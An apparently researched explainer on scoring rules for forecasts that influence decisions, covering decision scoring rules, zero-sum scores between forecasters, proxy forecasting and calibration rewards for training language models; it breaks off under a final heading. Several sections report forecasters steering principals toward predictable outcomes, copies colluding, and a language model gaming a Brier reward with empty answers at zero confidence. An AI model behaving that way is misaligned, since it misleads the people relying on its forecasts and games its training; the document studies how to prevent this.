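The second part corrects for chance variation in p̂. With two trials, the formula simplifies to (y₁ − r)(y₂ − r), where y₁ and y₂ are the results. If the trials are independent, each factor averages p − r, so the product averages (p − r)². For a report of 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 after two successes, 0.04 after two failures, and −0.16 after one of each. If the true chance p is 0.5, the average penalty is 0.09.

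Suppose the principal always takes the action with the higher report. The forecaster with beliefs of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B expects a charge of zero for an honest report. It also expects zero if it reports 0.2 for A, because the principal then takes B and tests only that forecast, which is accurate. The forecaster no longer gains by misleading her, but it does not lose either, so a small outside interest in B could be enough to make it misreport.

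If the decision rule has full support, honesty becomes the only best report, but the incentive may be weak. If the principal takes the less favoured action with probability 0.1, the false report has an expected charge of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009. With a probability of 0.01, this falls to 0.0009. Inverse-probability weighting keeps the expected charge at 0.09 in both cases but requires large, rare payments, whereas the charge for two trials never exceeds 1.

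Divergence scoring also works when the principal does not know the probabilities of her own actions, for example when many drivers respond to one traffic forecast. With weighting, she would have to estimate those probabilities, and Boeken and colleagues do not know whether she can do so without biasing the score. In their simulations, weighted scores based on estimated probabilities were biased in small samples, while the corrected divergence estimate was not. The bias shrank as the samples grew.

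The need for repeated results rules out many important decisions. A company cannot appoint the same chief executive twice under the same conditions. The results must also be independent, which is doubtful for two wind farms that depend on the same subsidy.

The proof also assumes that the forecaster knows the true chances, and honesty can fail when it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new drug helps either 20 or 80 per cent of patients, with equal probability, and knows that an older drug helps 40 per cent. Its honest forecasts are 0.5 and 0.4. If the principal gives the new drug to two patients, the forecaster expects a penalty of 0.09, because the true rate is 0.3 away from its forecast either way. It expects no penalty for the older drug. If the principal chooses the drug with the higher forecast with probability 0.9, the expected penalty is 0.081 for honest forecasts but 0.013 if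 the forecaster reports 0.3 for the new drug. The forecaster again gains by steering the principal away from the better option, this time because it is unsure of the success rate. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this problem because it scores single results, and the forecaster believes the new drug has a 0.5 chance of helping any single patient.

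## Paying for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts

A principal who does not want to choose at random can ask the forecaster to name the best action and predict only its result, instead of forecasting the result of every action. She then always follows the recommendation and compares the prediction with what happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, worked out which payments make honesty optimal in this setting. These payments can give the forecaster a strict incentive to recommend the best action and report its expected utility honestly, but they can elicit almost no other information about the result.

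Their example is a firm that faces a major strategic choice and hires an expert who knows more than it does. The firm commits in advance to a payment that can depend on the expert's prediction and on what happens, though not on what would have happened under another choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a payment a decision scoring rule. (Chen and colleagues use the term differently, for payments that depend on a forecast for every action and on the probability of each action, such as scores with inverse-probability weighting.)

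The easiest way to get a good recommendation is to give the forecaster a fixed share of the result. Chen and colleagues suggest this for the company choosing between solar and wind, because an expert who receives a percentage of the profit wants the company to pick the more profitable project. The expert must be risk-neutral, since a cautious one might recommend a safer project with a lower expected profit. The company must also follow the advice, or it will never see how the recommended project turns out. A principal can ignore the advice only when her choice does not affect the outcome, as with the umbrella. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) points out that she can then score the recommendation by the value it would have had, given the outcome she observed.

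A fixed share gives the forecaster no reason to predict the result accurately, because the payment does not depend on the prediction. A firm that has to hire staff and arrange loans for the project would like an accurate prediction too.

### Why the Brier score produces bad recommendations

Suppose the principal pays for accuracy with the Brier score. Oesterheld and Conitzer use a positive version for any number of outcomes, which is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. In their example, the best action has m equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to end badly. An honest forecast for the bad action scores 2 − 1 = 1. An honest forecast for the best action scores

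2/m − m × (1/m)² = 1/m

With ten outcomes, the forecaster expects to earn 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the action that is certain to fail, so it recommends the failing action and correctly predicts the failure. Asking about only one action removes the untested forecasts, but the forecaster still has a reason to steer the principal because it earns more when outcomes are predictable.

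### The simplest rule that works

Let y now stand for the utility the principal ends up with, r for the expected utility the forecaster reports, and μ for the expected utility it actually believes in. If expected utilities are always positive, the simplest rule in Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper pays

r × y − r²/2

The forecaster's expected payment is then

rμ − r²/2 = μ²/2 − (r − μ)²/2

Only the last term contains the report, and it is zero when r equals μ. An honest forecaster therefore expects μ²/2. This rises with μ, so the forecaster does best by recommending the action with the highest expected utility.

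The forecaster who believed that actions A and B had success chances of 0.5 and 0.25 could gain under the Brier score by steering the principal to B. Under the new rule, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it loses by doing so:

| Recommendation | Reported chance of success | Expected Brier score | Expected payment under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
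| A | 0.20 | −0.34 | 0.080 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.031 |

When the result is simply success or failure, the new rule is closely related to the Brier score. Since y² = y when y is 0 or 1, doubling the payment gives

2ry − r² = y − (r − y)²

This is the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success. Under the Brier score alone, a certain failure is as good for the forecaster as a certain success. The bonus changes the convex curve from −p(1 − p) to p². Its curvature is unchanged, so the penalty for misreporting is the same, but the curve now rises over the whole range from p = 0 to p = 1.

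The bonus is only just large enough. With a bonus of 0.8, the curve would be p² − 0.2p, which is below zero when the chance of success is between 0 and 0.2. A forecaster whose best option had a 10 per cent chance of success would then prefer to recommend an option that was certain to fail.

### Shares at rising prices

The rule can also be read as a sale of shares in the principal's project. A share pays y, so a forecaster who reports r receives r shares and pays r²/2 for them. That is the total cost if the price starts at zero and rises steadily as the forecaster buys, reaching r after r shares:

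∫₀ʳ x dx = r²/2

The forecaster keeps buying while the price is below what it believes a share is worth, and stops when the price reaches that value, μ. If μ is 0.5, it buys half a share at prices rising from 0 to 0.5. It pays 0.125 in total and expects to receive 0.25, for an expected profit of 0.125. The amount it buys reveals its estimate, and owning shares gives it a reason to recommend the best action.

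Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule gives or sells the forecaster shares in this way. The prices must not depend on which action the forecaster recommends. For example, a firm might sell the first 100 shares at $10 each, the next 100 at $12 and the next 100 at $15. A forecaster that buys exactly 200 values a share at between $12 and $15. If every action would make a share worth less than $10, the forecaster buys nothing and does not care which action the firm takes. The firm can prevent this indifference by giving the forecaster a few shares at the start.

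The convex curve behind ordinary scoring rules describes these payments too. Let W(μ) be the most a forecaster can expect when its recommended action has expected utility μ. The payment for reporting r is

W(r) + W′(r)(y − r)

where W′(r), the slope of the curve at r, is the number of shares. As before, the curve must be convex. The new requirement is that it must never fall, which means that the number of shares can't be negative.

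The simplest rule breaks this requirement if expected utilities can be negative. An honest report of −1 has an expected payment of 0.5, compared with 0.125 for an honest report of 0.5. A forecaster who reports −1 holds minus one share, which is a bet against the project, and profits by recommending an action that loses money. The principal can avoid this by measuring utility from the worst possible result. For example, if she can't lose more than 3, she can use y + 3 in place of y.

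Oesterheld and Conitzer also cover a principal who privately learns something before she acts. For example, a firm might run a confidential product test after hearing from the forecaster. The forecaster recommends one action if the test goes well and another if it goes badly, and receives some shares that pay only in the first case and others that pay only in the second. The firm can also ask for the probability that the test will go well, and can safely pay for that forecast using the Brier score because the recommendation does not affect the test.

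### Why the principal can elicit only the expected utility

The firm might also want to know how risky the recommended project is. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about that risk. Apart from some extreme cases, two forecasts with the same expected utility must earn the same payment.

Suppose a project can return 0, 50 or 100. One action returns 50 for certain, and another returns 0 or 100 with equal chance. Suppose also that an honest forecaster would expect a higher payment for recommending the certain 50. If the gamble's chance of returning 100 were very slightly higher, the gamble would be the better action for the firm. But the expected payment for recommending it would change only slightly, so the forecaster would still recommend the certain 50. If recommending the gamble had the higher expected payment instead, slightly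 lowering its chance of returning 100 would cause the opposite mistake. The two recommendations must therefore have the same expected payment, which we can call W.

Now suppose the forecaster knows that its recommended action will return 50, but reports a 25 per cent chance of 0, a 50 per cent chance of 50 and a 25 per cent chance of 100. This false forecast is an even mixture of the certain 50 and the gamble. Its mean is also 50, so it would earn W on average if it were true. W is therefore the average of what the false forecast earns when the return is certain to be 50 and what it earns when the return comes from the gamble. Neither amount can be more than W, or the false forecast would earn more than an honest one. Since the two amounts average W, both must equal W. The forecaster therefore loses nothing by reporting a wide spread when it knows the result exactly.

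One exception is a forecast that rules out something that could happen. If the forecaster calls bankruptcy impossible and the firm then goes bankrupt, the firm can penalize the forecaster. But it can't give the forecaster a strict incentive to say whether the chance is 1 or 10 per cent, unless the difference changes the expected utility. If bankruptcy would be especially harmful, the firm should give it a very low utility when it sets the payment. The recommendation will then take the danger into account, although the forecaster still has to be honest about only one number, the expected utility.

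This limitation does not apply when there are only two outcomes, because the expected utility then determines the chance of each. Othman and Sandholm had already studied that case in 2010.

Unlike randomizing, paying for a recommendation lets the principal always take the best action and avoids very large payments for unlikely choices. But it provides no strict incentive for honest forecasts of the other actions or of the full range of results.

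### Two rules that elicit more

In 2014, Chen and colleagues studied a similar setting and found payments that do elicit the probability of every outcome along with the best action. They allow the principal to have preferences other than maximizing expected utility. A payment that leads the forecaster to recommend the principal's favourite action, which they call a recommendation rule, exists exactly when some convex function of the outcome probabilities ranks the actions as the principal does and its slopes meet a technical condition. If the function is strictly convex, the same payment can also give the forecaster a strict incentive to report every outcome's probability truthfully.

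Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it is convex but not strictly convex. A principal who cares only about expected utility is indifferent between the certain 50, the gamble and any mixture of the two. A function that ranks actions as she does must give all of these the same value, which a strictly convex function can't do. So Chen and colleagues' result does not contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem.

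A principal with strictly convex preferences values predictability for its own sake. In the extreme case, she cares only about how predictable the result is, and the Brier score is the right recommendation rule for her. In a milder case, the operator of an electricity grid might accept slightly less power on average to know more precisely how much will arrive. The operator could pay the forecaster a share of the output plus a score for accuracy.

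Boeken and colleagues propose the same kind of sum for a principal who does maximize expected utility, if she knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. With utility and the accuracy score both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, she pays

utility + Δ × accuracy score

A forecaster that recommends a worse action loses more than Δ in expected utility and gains at most Δ in accuracy, so it recommends the best action. If the accuracy score is strictly proper, the forecaster also has a strict incentive to report its true probabilities for all of that action's possible results.

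This avoids the theorem because the proof compares actions whose expected utilities are almost equal, and the principal knows she will never face such a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their result depends on paying the forecaster in a single currency. If a forecaster cared first about the value of its shares and used accuracy only to break ties, the principal could reward accuracy without distorting the recommendation. A known gap between the actions' expected utilities makes a similar arrangement possible with ordinary money.

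The incentive for accuracy is weak when the gap between the actions' expected returns is small. Suppose action A is equally likely to return 0.2, 0.6 or 1, and action B always returns 0.5. The principal knows that the gap is at least 0.1, so she gives accuracy a weight of 0.05. With the positive Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest forecaster's expected payment is 0.633 for recommending A and 0.55 for recommending B. If the forecaster recommends A but reports probabilities of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 for its three returns, the expected payment falls by only about 0.002.

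A principal who overestimates the gap gets bad advice. With a weight of 0.4, the forecaster expects 0.867 for A and 0.9 for B, so it recommends B, the worse action. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a principal might know of a gap when deciding whether to take a "high-risk, high-reward" action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. But high stakes do not guarantee a large gap, because a risky operation can have almost the same expected utility as doing nothing.

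### Training language models with the same rule

A reward equivalent to the simplest decision scoring rule is now used to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and the training program adjusts it to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward for questions with known answers is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

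Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead ask the model to give an answer and then state its confidence, r, that the answer is right. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (r − y)²

RLCR, short for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", uses the reward 2ry − r², where r is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is twice the simplest decision scoring rule. The answer corresponds to the recommended action, and the confidence to the forecast of its result. If an answer has probability p of being right, an honest model's expected reward is p², so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state the true confidence. Since an answer is either right or wrong, the confidence gives the full probability distribution of the result. If the questions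 allowed partial credit, the same rule would elicit only the expected mark.

### What happens without the bonus for a correct answer

The Brier term alone would favour answers that are sure to be wrong. Even if the model's best answer to a question has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a nonsense answer given with zero confidence would score better.

| Reward | Best answer, confidence 0.6 | Nonsense, confidence 0 |
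|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brier term alone | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier term (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | 0 |

Damani and colleagues tested the Brier term alone on a model they had already trained for accuracy. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated. They prevented this by applying the Brier term only to the part of the output that came after the answer. Accuracy then stayed at 62 per cent, because the reward for calibration no longer influenced the choice of answer.

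The logarithmic score can cause the same problem even with a bonus for correctness. At low confidence, a correct answer is penalised more than a wrong one, and Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus must be at least as large as the biggest such difference. For the Brier score, the difference at confidence r is 1 − 2r, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no bonus is enough. With the logarithmic score and a bonus of 1, a model would do better to give a nonsense answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

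They demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also answer "−1" with zero confidence. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34 per cent of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fall back on evasive answers, and its accuracy was only 2.6 percentage points lower than with the Brier score. The game's instructions offered the evasive answer, which may have made it easier for the model to learn. Damani and colleagues think that the data and the size of the model determine whether it learns to evade.

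### How well the trained models know when they are right

Damani and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often lacked information it needed. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

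| Training data and method | Accuracy on similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy on other kinds of question | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness alone | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
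| Mathematics, correctness plus separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. But the models trained on correctness alone had never learned to state their confidence, so they are an easy comparison. The separate classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answer is right, is a harder one. RLCR's advantage over it was small on HotpotQA. On mathematics the two had the same calibration error, and the classifier was better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. RLCR did better on unfamiliar kinds of question, and it needs only one model. Even so, an average gap of 0.21 or 0.25 between confidence and accuracy is too large for users to rely on the stated confidence as it stands.

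Some of the improvement came from asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward mattered more. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness alone to write the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis. The gains also varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

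### Confidence as a choice at every price

The reading of the rule as a sale of shares also applies to a language model's confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a system that passes on a model's answer only if the stated confidence is at least some target t, and otherwise abstains. The system scores 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These are the profits from buying a share at price t, where the share pays 1 if the answer is right. Adding up the scores over all targets from 0 to 1 gives

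∫₀ʳ (y − t) dt = ry − r²/2

which is half the RLCR reward. A model trained with RLCR is therefore learning to serve users with every possible target, just as the Brier score averages over users with every possible threshold.

Training a model for a single target teaches it much less. Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know". A model does best under this reward by answering whenever its chance of being right is above one half, whether that chance is 55 or 95 per cent. The model trained this way was as accurate on HotpotQA as the one trained with RLCR, but its calibration error was 0.31 when it was told to answer every question and state its confidence.

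Models often state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this does little harm, because under mild conditions on the reward, the best report is one of the two available numbers on either side of the true chance. Under RLCR, it is the nearer one.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) criticizes the RLCR reward because a correct answer given with zero confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer given with zero confidence. It tests a version that multiplies the Brier term by one third, which can be rewritten as

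y − (r − y)²/3 = (2/3)y + (1/3)(2ry − r²)

This modified reward is two thirds of the correctness reward plus a third of the RLCR reward. Honest reporting is still optimal, and the model has a stronger incentive than under RLCR to improve answers that are almost certainly wrong. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0 to 10 per cent increases the expected reward by only 0.01 under RLCR, compared with 0.07 under the modified reward and 0.1 under correctness alone. The difference could matter most on hard problems, where a model must learn from rare successes.

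## Using several forecasters so that the best action can always be taken

With two or more forecasters, the principal can always take the best action and still reward honest forecasts of all its possible outcomes. With inverse-probability weighting, she would have to choose at random, and if she paid one forecaster for a recommendation, she would learn only the expected utility. But using several forecasters requires her to rely on assumptions about what they know and whether they cooperate with each other.

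### Paying each forecaster relative to the other

Hudson gives the example of an intensive-care unit that can offer a patient extra care. The patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without it and a 20 per cent chance with it. A single forecaster paid by the Brier score expects a score of −0.16 if it reports both chances honestly, because the unit then gives the extra care. If it instead reports a 95 per cent chance of death with extra care, the unit withholds the care and the forecaster expects a higher score of −0.09.

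Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the other's. Suppose they report r₁ and r₂ for the action taken, and the true chance is p. With the Brier score, the first forecaster expects

(r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)²

The reward for predictability, −p(1 − p), appears in both scores, so it cancels. If the first forecaster is honest, r₁ equals p and its expected payment is (r₂ − p)², which is never negative, whichever action the principal takes. If both are honest, each expects zero with or without extra care, so neither gains by influencing the unit's choice.

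A trader in a decision market is also paid relative to an earlier forecast, but can gain by steering the principal to whichever action that forecast was most wrong about. Hudson's main theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both forecasters know the true chances.

The two payments always add up to zero, and with the Brier score each lies between -1 and 1. The principal can add a flat fee to make taking part worthwhile. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this kind work, though each forecaster's payment can include an added amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. An incentive for honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

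### Making a shared lie unstable

Even when forecasters gain nothing by steering the decision, both may tell the same lie. If both claim that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care, the unit withholds it and both expect a score of zero, as they would if they were honest. Whether this lie is stable depends on how the principal combines the forecasts.

Hudson's first rule is to believe the more favourable forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. Either forecaster can now abandon the shared lie and report the true 20 per cent. The unit then gives the extra care, and the honest forecaster expects to gain 0.75², or about 0.56, at the other's expense. The rule also discourages exaggeration. If both forecasters claim that only 10 per cent of patients die without extra care, the unit withholds it. One of them can then correct its forecast to 90 per cent and expect to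 gain 0.64. The decision stays the same because the unit still believes the other forecaster.

A set of reports is a Nash equilibrium if no forecaster can do better by changing its own report alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the principal takes the best action and both forecasts for that action are correct. If the unit instead believed the less favourable forecast, and withheld the extra care when the options looked equally bad, a single forecaster could block the care by claiming that it always kills, and nobody would test the claim.

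When two forecasters disagree, a principal who doesn't want to ignore half of what she hears can average their forecasts, as long as her preferences satisfy a condition that expected-utility maximizers meet. But averaging can fail with three forecasters. Suppose one treatment saves 80 per cent of patients and another saves 60 per cent, and all three forecasters report the second correctly but claim that the first saves nobody. Even if one of them switches to claiming 100 per cent for the first and zero for the second, the averages are 33 and 40 per cent, so the hospital still uses the second. Two forecasters acting together could get the first treatment chosen and expect to gain 0.32 each. Hudson proves that averaging works with any number of forecasters if every group of them can coordinate like this.

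### What the forecasts for other actions are worth

In equilibrium, the forecasts for actions not taken can still be false, but only within a limit. Suppose drug X saves 50 per cent of patients and drug Y saves 45 per cent, and one forecaster reports only 30 per cent for Y. The other can report 51 per cent for Y, so that the hospital uses it. This forecast is wrong by 6 points and the first by 15, so the second forecaster expects to gain about 0.02. A forecast for Y is safe from this only if it is between 40 and 50 per cent.

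The limit is much looser for clearly worse actions. If Y saved only 25 per cent of patients, any forecast for it from zero to 50 per cent would be safe. The logarithmic score would rule out a forecast of zero, because that forecast has an infinite expected penalty if Y can save anyone.

To get strict honesty about every action, the principal can take an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise take the best action. If the forecasters all told the same lie about an action and one of them corrected it, the principal would then take that action and test their forecasts. But Hudson points out that this rule fails if the forecasts contain even slight errors, because the forecasters would then disagree a little about every action, and the choice would have nothing to do with what the principal wants.

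A more practical option is to choose at random among only the acceptable actions. Hudson shows that, if the principal believes the more favourable forecasts and her probabilities respond to them sensibly, both forecasters must be honest about every action that might be taken. A hospital could therefore choose at random between two good drugs and never use one that it expected to harm patients. With a single forecaster or a decision market, a strict incentive for honesty about every action requires giving even the harmful drug some chance of being used.

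The principal also doesn't have to ask about every action separately. She can split the options in half, ask what would happen if she continued the search within each half, and keep the half with the better forecast. With 1,024 options, this takes ten comparisons. The forecasters can work backwards from the last comparison, so the forecast for each half describes the best option in it. Hudson reduces the search to one comparison by first asking a forecaster which action the principal will end up taking, then comparing that action with all the rest.

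### When one forecaster knows more

The argument is much weaker when the forecasters have different information. Suppose the intensive-care unit averages two forecasts, and one forecaster knows nothing and reports 50 per cent for everything. Its Brier score is −0.25 whatever happens, so the other forecaster's payment is its own Brier score plus 0.25. This fully restores the reward for predictability. If the informed forecaster is honest, the unit gives the extra care and the forecaster expects a payment of 0.09. If it claims that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care, the averages are 72.5 per cent with the care and 70 per cent without, so the unit withholds the care and the forecaster expects 0.16.

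Believing the more favourable forecast does not solve the problem either. Suppose both forecasters know that drug X saves 50 per cent of patients. One also knows that drug Y saves 45 per cent, but the other thinks Y saves nobody. If the better-informed forecaster reports 51 per cent for Y, the hospital uses the worse drug, and that forecaster expects to gain about 0.2 from the other's mistake.

Hudson has not found a theorem that covers private information. In a report on the project, Hudson doubts that a solution exists without unrealistic further assumptions, but considers the problem less urgent when both forecasters are copies of one model. Copies do have the same information, but a model that expected its copy to always give the same report as itself would expect a score of zero whatever it reported, so it would have no reason to be honest.

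Two forecasters could also collude. If they agree on a lie, they lose nothing in total, because their payments always add up to zero, so a small outside interest could be enough to motivate them. But each could gain by breaking the agreement, so it is hard to keep unless they can enforce it or expect to deal with each other again.

### Experiments with zero-sum training

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that used eight variables describing the situation to forecast the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated principal usually took the action that looked best, and the training method deliberately let the forecasting model improve its score by influencing her choice.

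With ordinary training, the model became very accurate about the action taken. Its accuracy across all actions improved early on but then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. The decline reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the principal from taking it. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions kept improving and the principal ended up with higher utility.

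Hudson then tried to remove the manipulation from models that had already learned it. One method trained the model against an exact copy of itself. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. A third stopped the training signal from passing through the principal's choice. Dropout removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the third method, but its advantage over training against an exact copy was not statistically significant.

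The results held when Hudson replaced the logarithmic score with the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or used more than two of them. In the main experiments, the principal gave every action some probability, so those experiments do not directly test the claim that she can always take the best one. In one variation she ruled out the worse half of the actions, and the results were similar. All the forecasts came from a single model, so the experiments provide little evidence about forecasters with very different knowledge.

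### One forecaster to recommend and another to predict

Caspar Oesterheld suggested a simpler arrangement to Hudson. One forecaster recommends an action and receives a share of the principal's utility. The other predicts the result of the recommended action and is paid according to a strictly proper score. The predictor has no say in the decision, so it cannot gain by trying to steer it, and the recommender's pay does not depend on how predictable the result is. Together they tell the principal the best action and give a full forecast of its results.

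The two forecasters do not need to know the same things, but the design does little to combine what they know. If only the predictor knows that the recommended treatment is dangerous, its warning comes after the treatment has been chosen. Asking the predictor about every treatment first would bring back its incentive to mislead. Letting the predictor see the recommender's estimate is safer.

Collusion is more tempting here than under zero-sum scoring. Suppose the recommender in the intensive-care unit receives 0.05 whenever a patient survives. Recommending against extra care lowers the chance of survival from 80 to 10 per cent, so the recommender loses 0.035 on average. But the predictor's expected Brier score rises by 0.07, so the predictor could pay the recommender to give bad advice and both would be better off. Paying the recommender more than 0.1 per survivor would remove this opportunity.

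Hudson mainly objected that the principal has to specify her utility to pay the recommender, whereas zero-sum scores depend only on the forecasts and what happens. Oesterheld replied that she needs to value only the outcome that occurs, after she has seen it. Under Hudson's design, she has to compare whole sets of possible outcomes in advance, which could be harder. Hudson also thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the forecasts than to let a system pursue a stated utility function that might leave something out. Oesterheld answered that the principal can make the choice herself under either design, by asking for full forecasts, choosing an action and then paying according to the utility she obtains. He also worried that forecasters would learn to find actions whose forecasts merely look good to people.

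Oesterheld is right that the principal does not need a complete utility function in advance, but she does need a trustworthy valuation of the outcome afterwards. Hudson notes that an outcome could change what she values or her ability to report it. A person's own rating of a result may be vulnerable to such changes, though a company's audited profit is fairly safe. Oesterheld accepted one clear advantage of zero-sum scoring, that it also works for principals who do not maximize expected utility, but he did not think this mattered much.

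### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

The principal can also avoid the problem by scoring forecasts of something her decision cannot affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) considers a company that must choose between two product lines. The principal has a private signal about one of them, such as the result of a small customer trial. Forecasters take turns predicting her signal, and she pays each one for improving on the previous forecast. She then combines the final forecast with her own signal and picks the better product. The forecasts cannot change her signal because it already exists.

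In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulation, each signal is right two thirds of the time, so a product with a chance p of succeeding has a 1/3 + p/3 chance of getting a favourable signal. Suppose both products start with an even chance of success, and one forecaster has a favourable signal about the first product while another has one about the second. Each forecaster should raise their estimate of their product's chance of success to 2/3, and so forecast a 5/9 chance that the principal's signal about it is favourable. Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example puts these forecasts at 0.67, but that is the chance of success, not of a favourable signal. If the principal's signal about the first product is unfavourable, she lowers her estimate of its chance of success back to 1/2 and chooses the second.

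The forecasters must not know in advance which product her signal concerns, or they would have no incentive to be honest about the other. The incentive is also weaker than it would be if she could score the outcome itself. A forecaster who moves the forecast of the signal from 1/2 to 5/9 expects a profit of about 0.003 under the Brier score if the signal concerns that product. Moving a forecast of success from 1/2 to 2/3 would earn nine times as much. The forecasters also have no reason to reveal anything that affects the product's success but not her signal, such as a rival's secret plans.

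A principal without a signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of her profit, or from two people whom she pays when their reports agree. She uses the pair's record on earlier tasks to penalize agreement that does not depend on what they saw. Wang and Pfeiffer warn that the people who supply the signal must not collude with each other or with the forecasters.

In their simulation of a three-agent system with two possible actions, the agents learned by trial and error. The forecasts stabilized after about 5 million rounds, and the decisions were then as good as those of a statistical model given every signal. The principal was also learning, and tried actions at random as she did. She needs to know how the forecasts and her signal relate to success before she can always take the best action, and a company that launches one product a year could not learn this by trial and error.

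### Why paid experts must not bet against the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payments work when several experts hold different private information and the principal cannot rule out in advance what any of them might know. They prove that each expert's payment must then follow the same rules as a single recommender's. In particular, no expert may short-sell shares in the project (sell shares they don't own in order to profit if the value falls).

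Suppose a share will be worth $100 if the firm chooses its best option and $60 if it chooses another. An expert who short-sells a share at $80 loses $20 if the firm chooses well and gains $20 if it chooses badly, so they have a reason to report false evidence. The firm can still let experts express doubt by giving them shares at the start and allowing them to sell some back.

The same theorem rules out paying experts according to how much their evidence changes the firm's decision. Two pieces of evidence must earn the same expected payment if they lead the expert to the same beliefs about the firm's expected utility and the other experts' evidence, even if only one of them changes the decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest instead paying experts according to how valuable their information is likely to be, as judged before anyone knows its content.

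One of Hudson's forecasters can profit when a project fails, if it gave the project a lower chance of success than its rival did. This does not contradict the theorem, because Hudson assumes that the forecasters have the same information, so neither could know something that could not be learned from the other's report. The predictor in Oesterheld's split design can also profit from a predictable failure, but cannot cause one. Proxy forecasting is consistent with the theorem, which allows the principal to pay for accurate forecasts of evidence that the experts cannot influence.

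| Design | What the forecasters must know | Collusion that would break it | What the principal needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum scores | The same things as each other | Both tell the same lie | A way to compare the forecast results |
| Recommender and predictor | The recommender must know which action is best | The predictor pays for a predictable choice | A reliable measure of the utility obtained |
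| Proxy forecasting | Something that helps to predict the signal | The supplier of the signal works with the forecasters | A signal, and knowledge of how it relates to success |
| Shares for every expert | No particular information, but they need shared starting beliefs | A deal with someone who gains from failure | A reliable measure of the utility obtained |

Two copies of one model come closest to meeting Hudson's requirement that forecasters have the same information, but they are also the most likely to misreport in the same way. Human experts usually know different things, so with them it is safer to have one recommend an action and another predict its outcome, provided the recommender has more at stake than the predictor could offer.

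## Forecasters who gain from the decision itself

A forecaster who cares what the principal decides may misreport even when the principal can score every forecast and the decision has no effect on the outcome. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who is choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a kickback if the mayor rents it. The mayor can score the forecast wherever she holds the ceremony, but if the kickback is large enough, the forecaster still gains by exaggerating the chance of rain.

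Principals often have to rely on such forecasters. In another of Boutilier's examples, a company's strategy chief asks a division head to estimate demand for a new product, and the division head will gain influence if the company develops it.

### Why a bonus moves the best report

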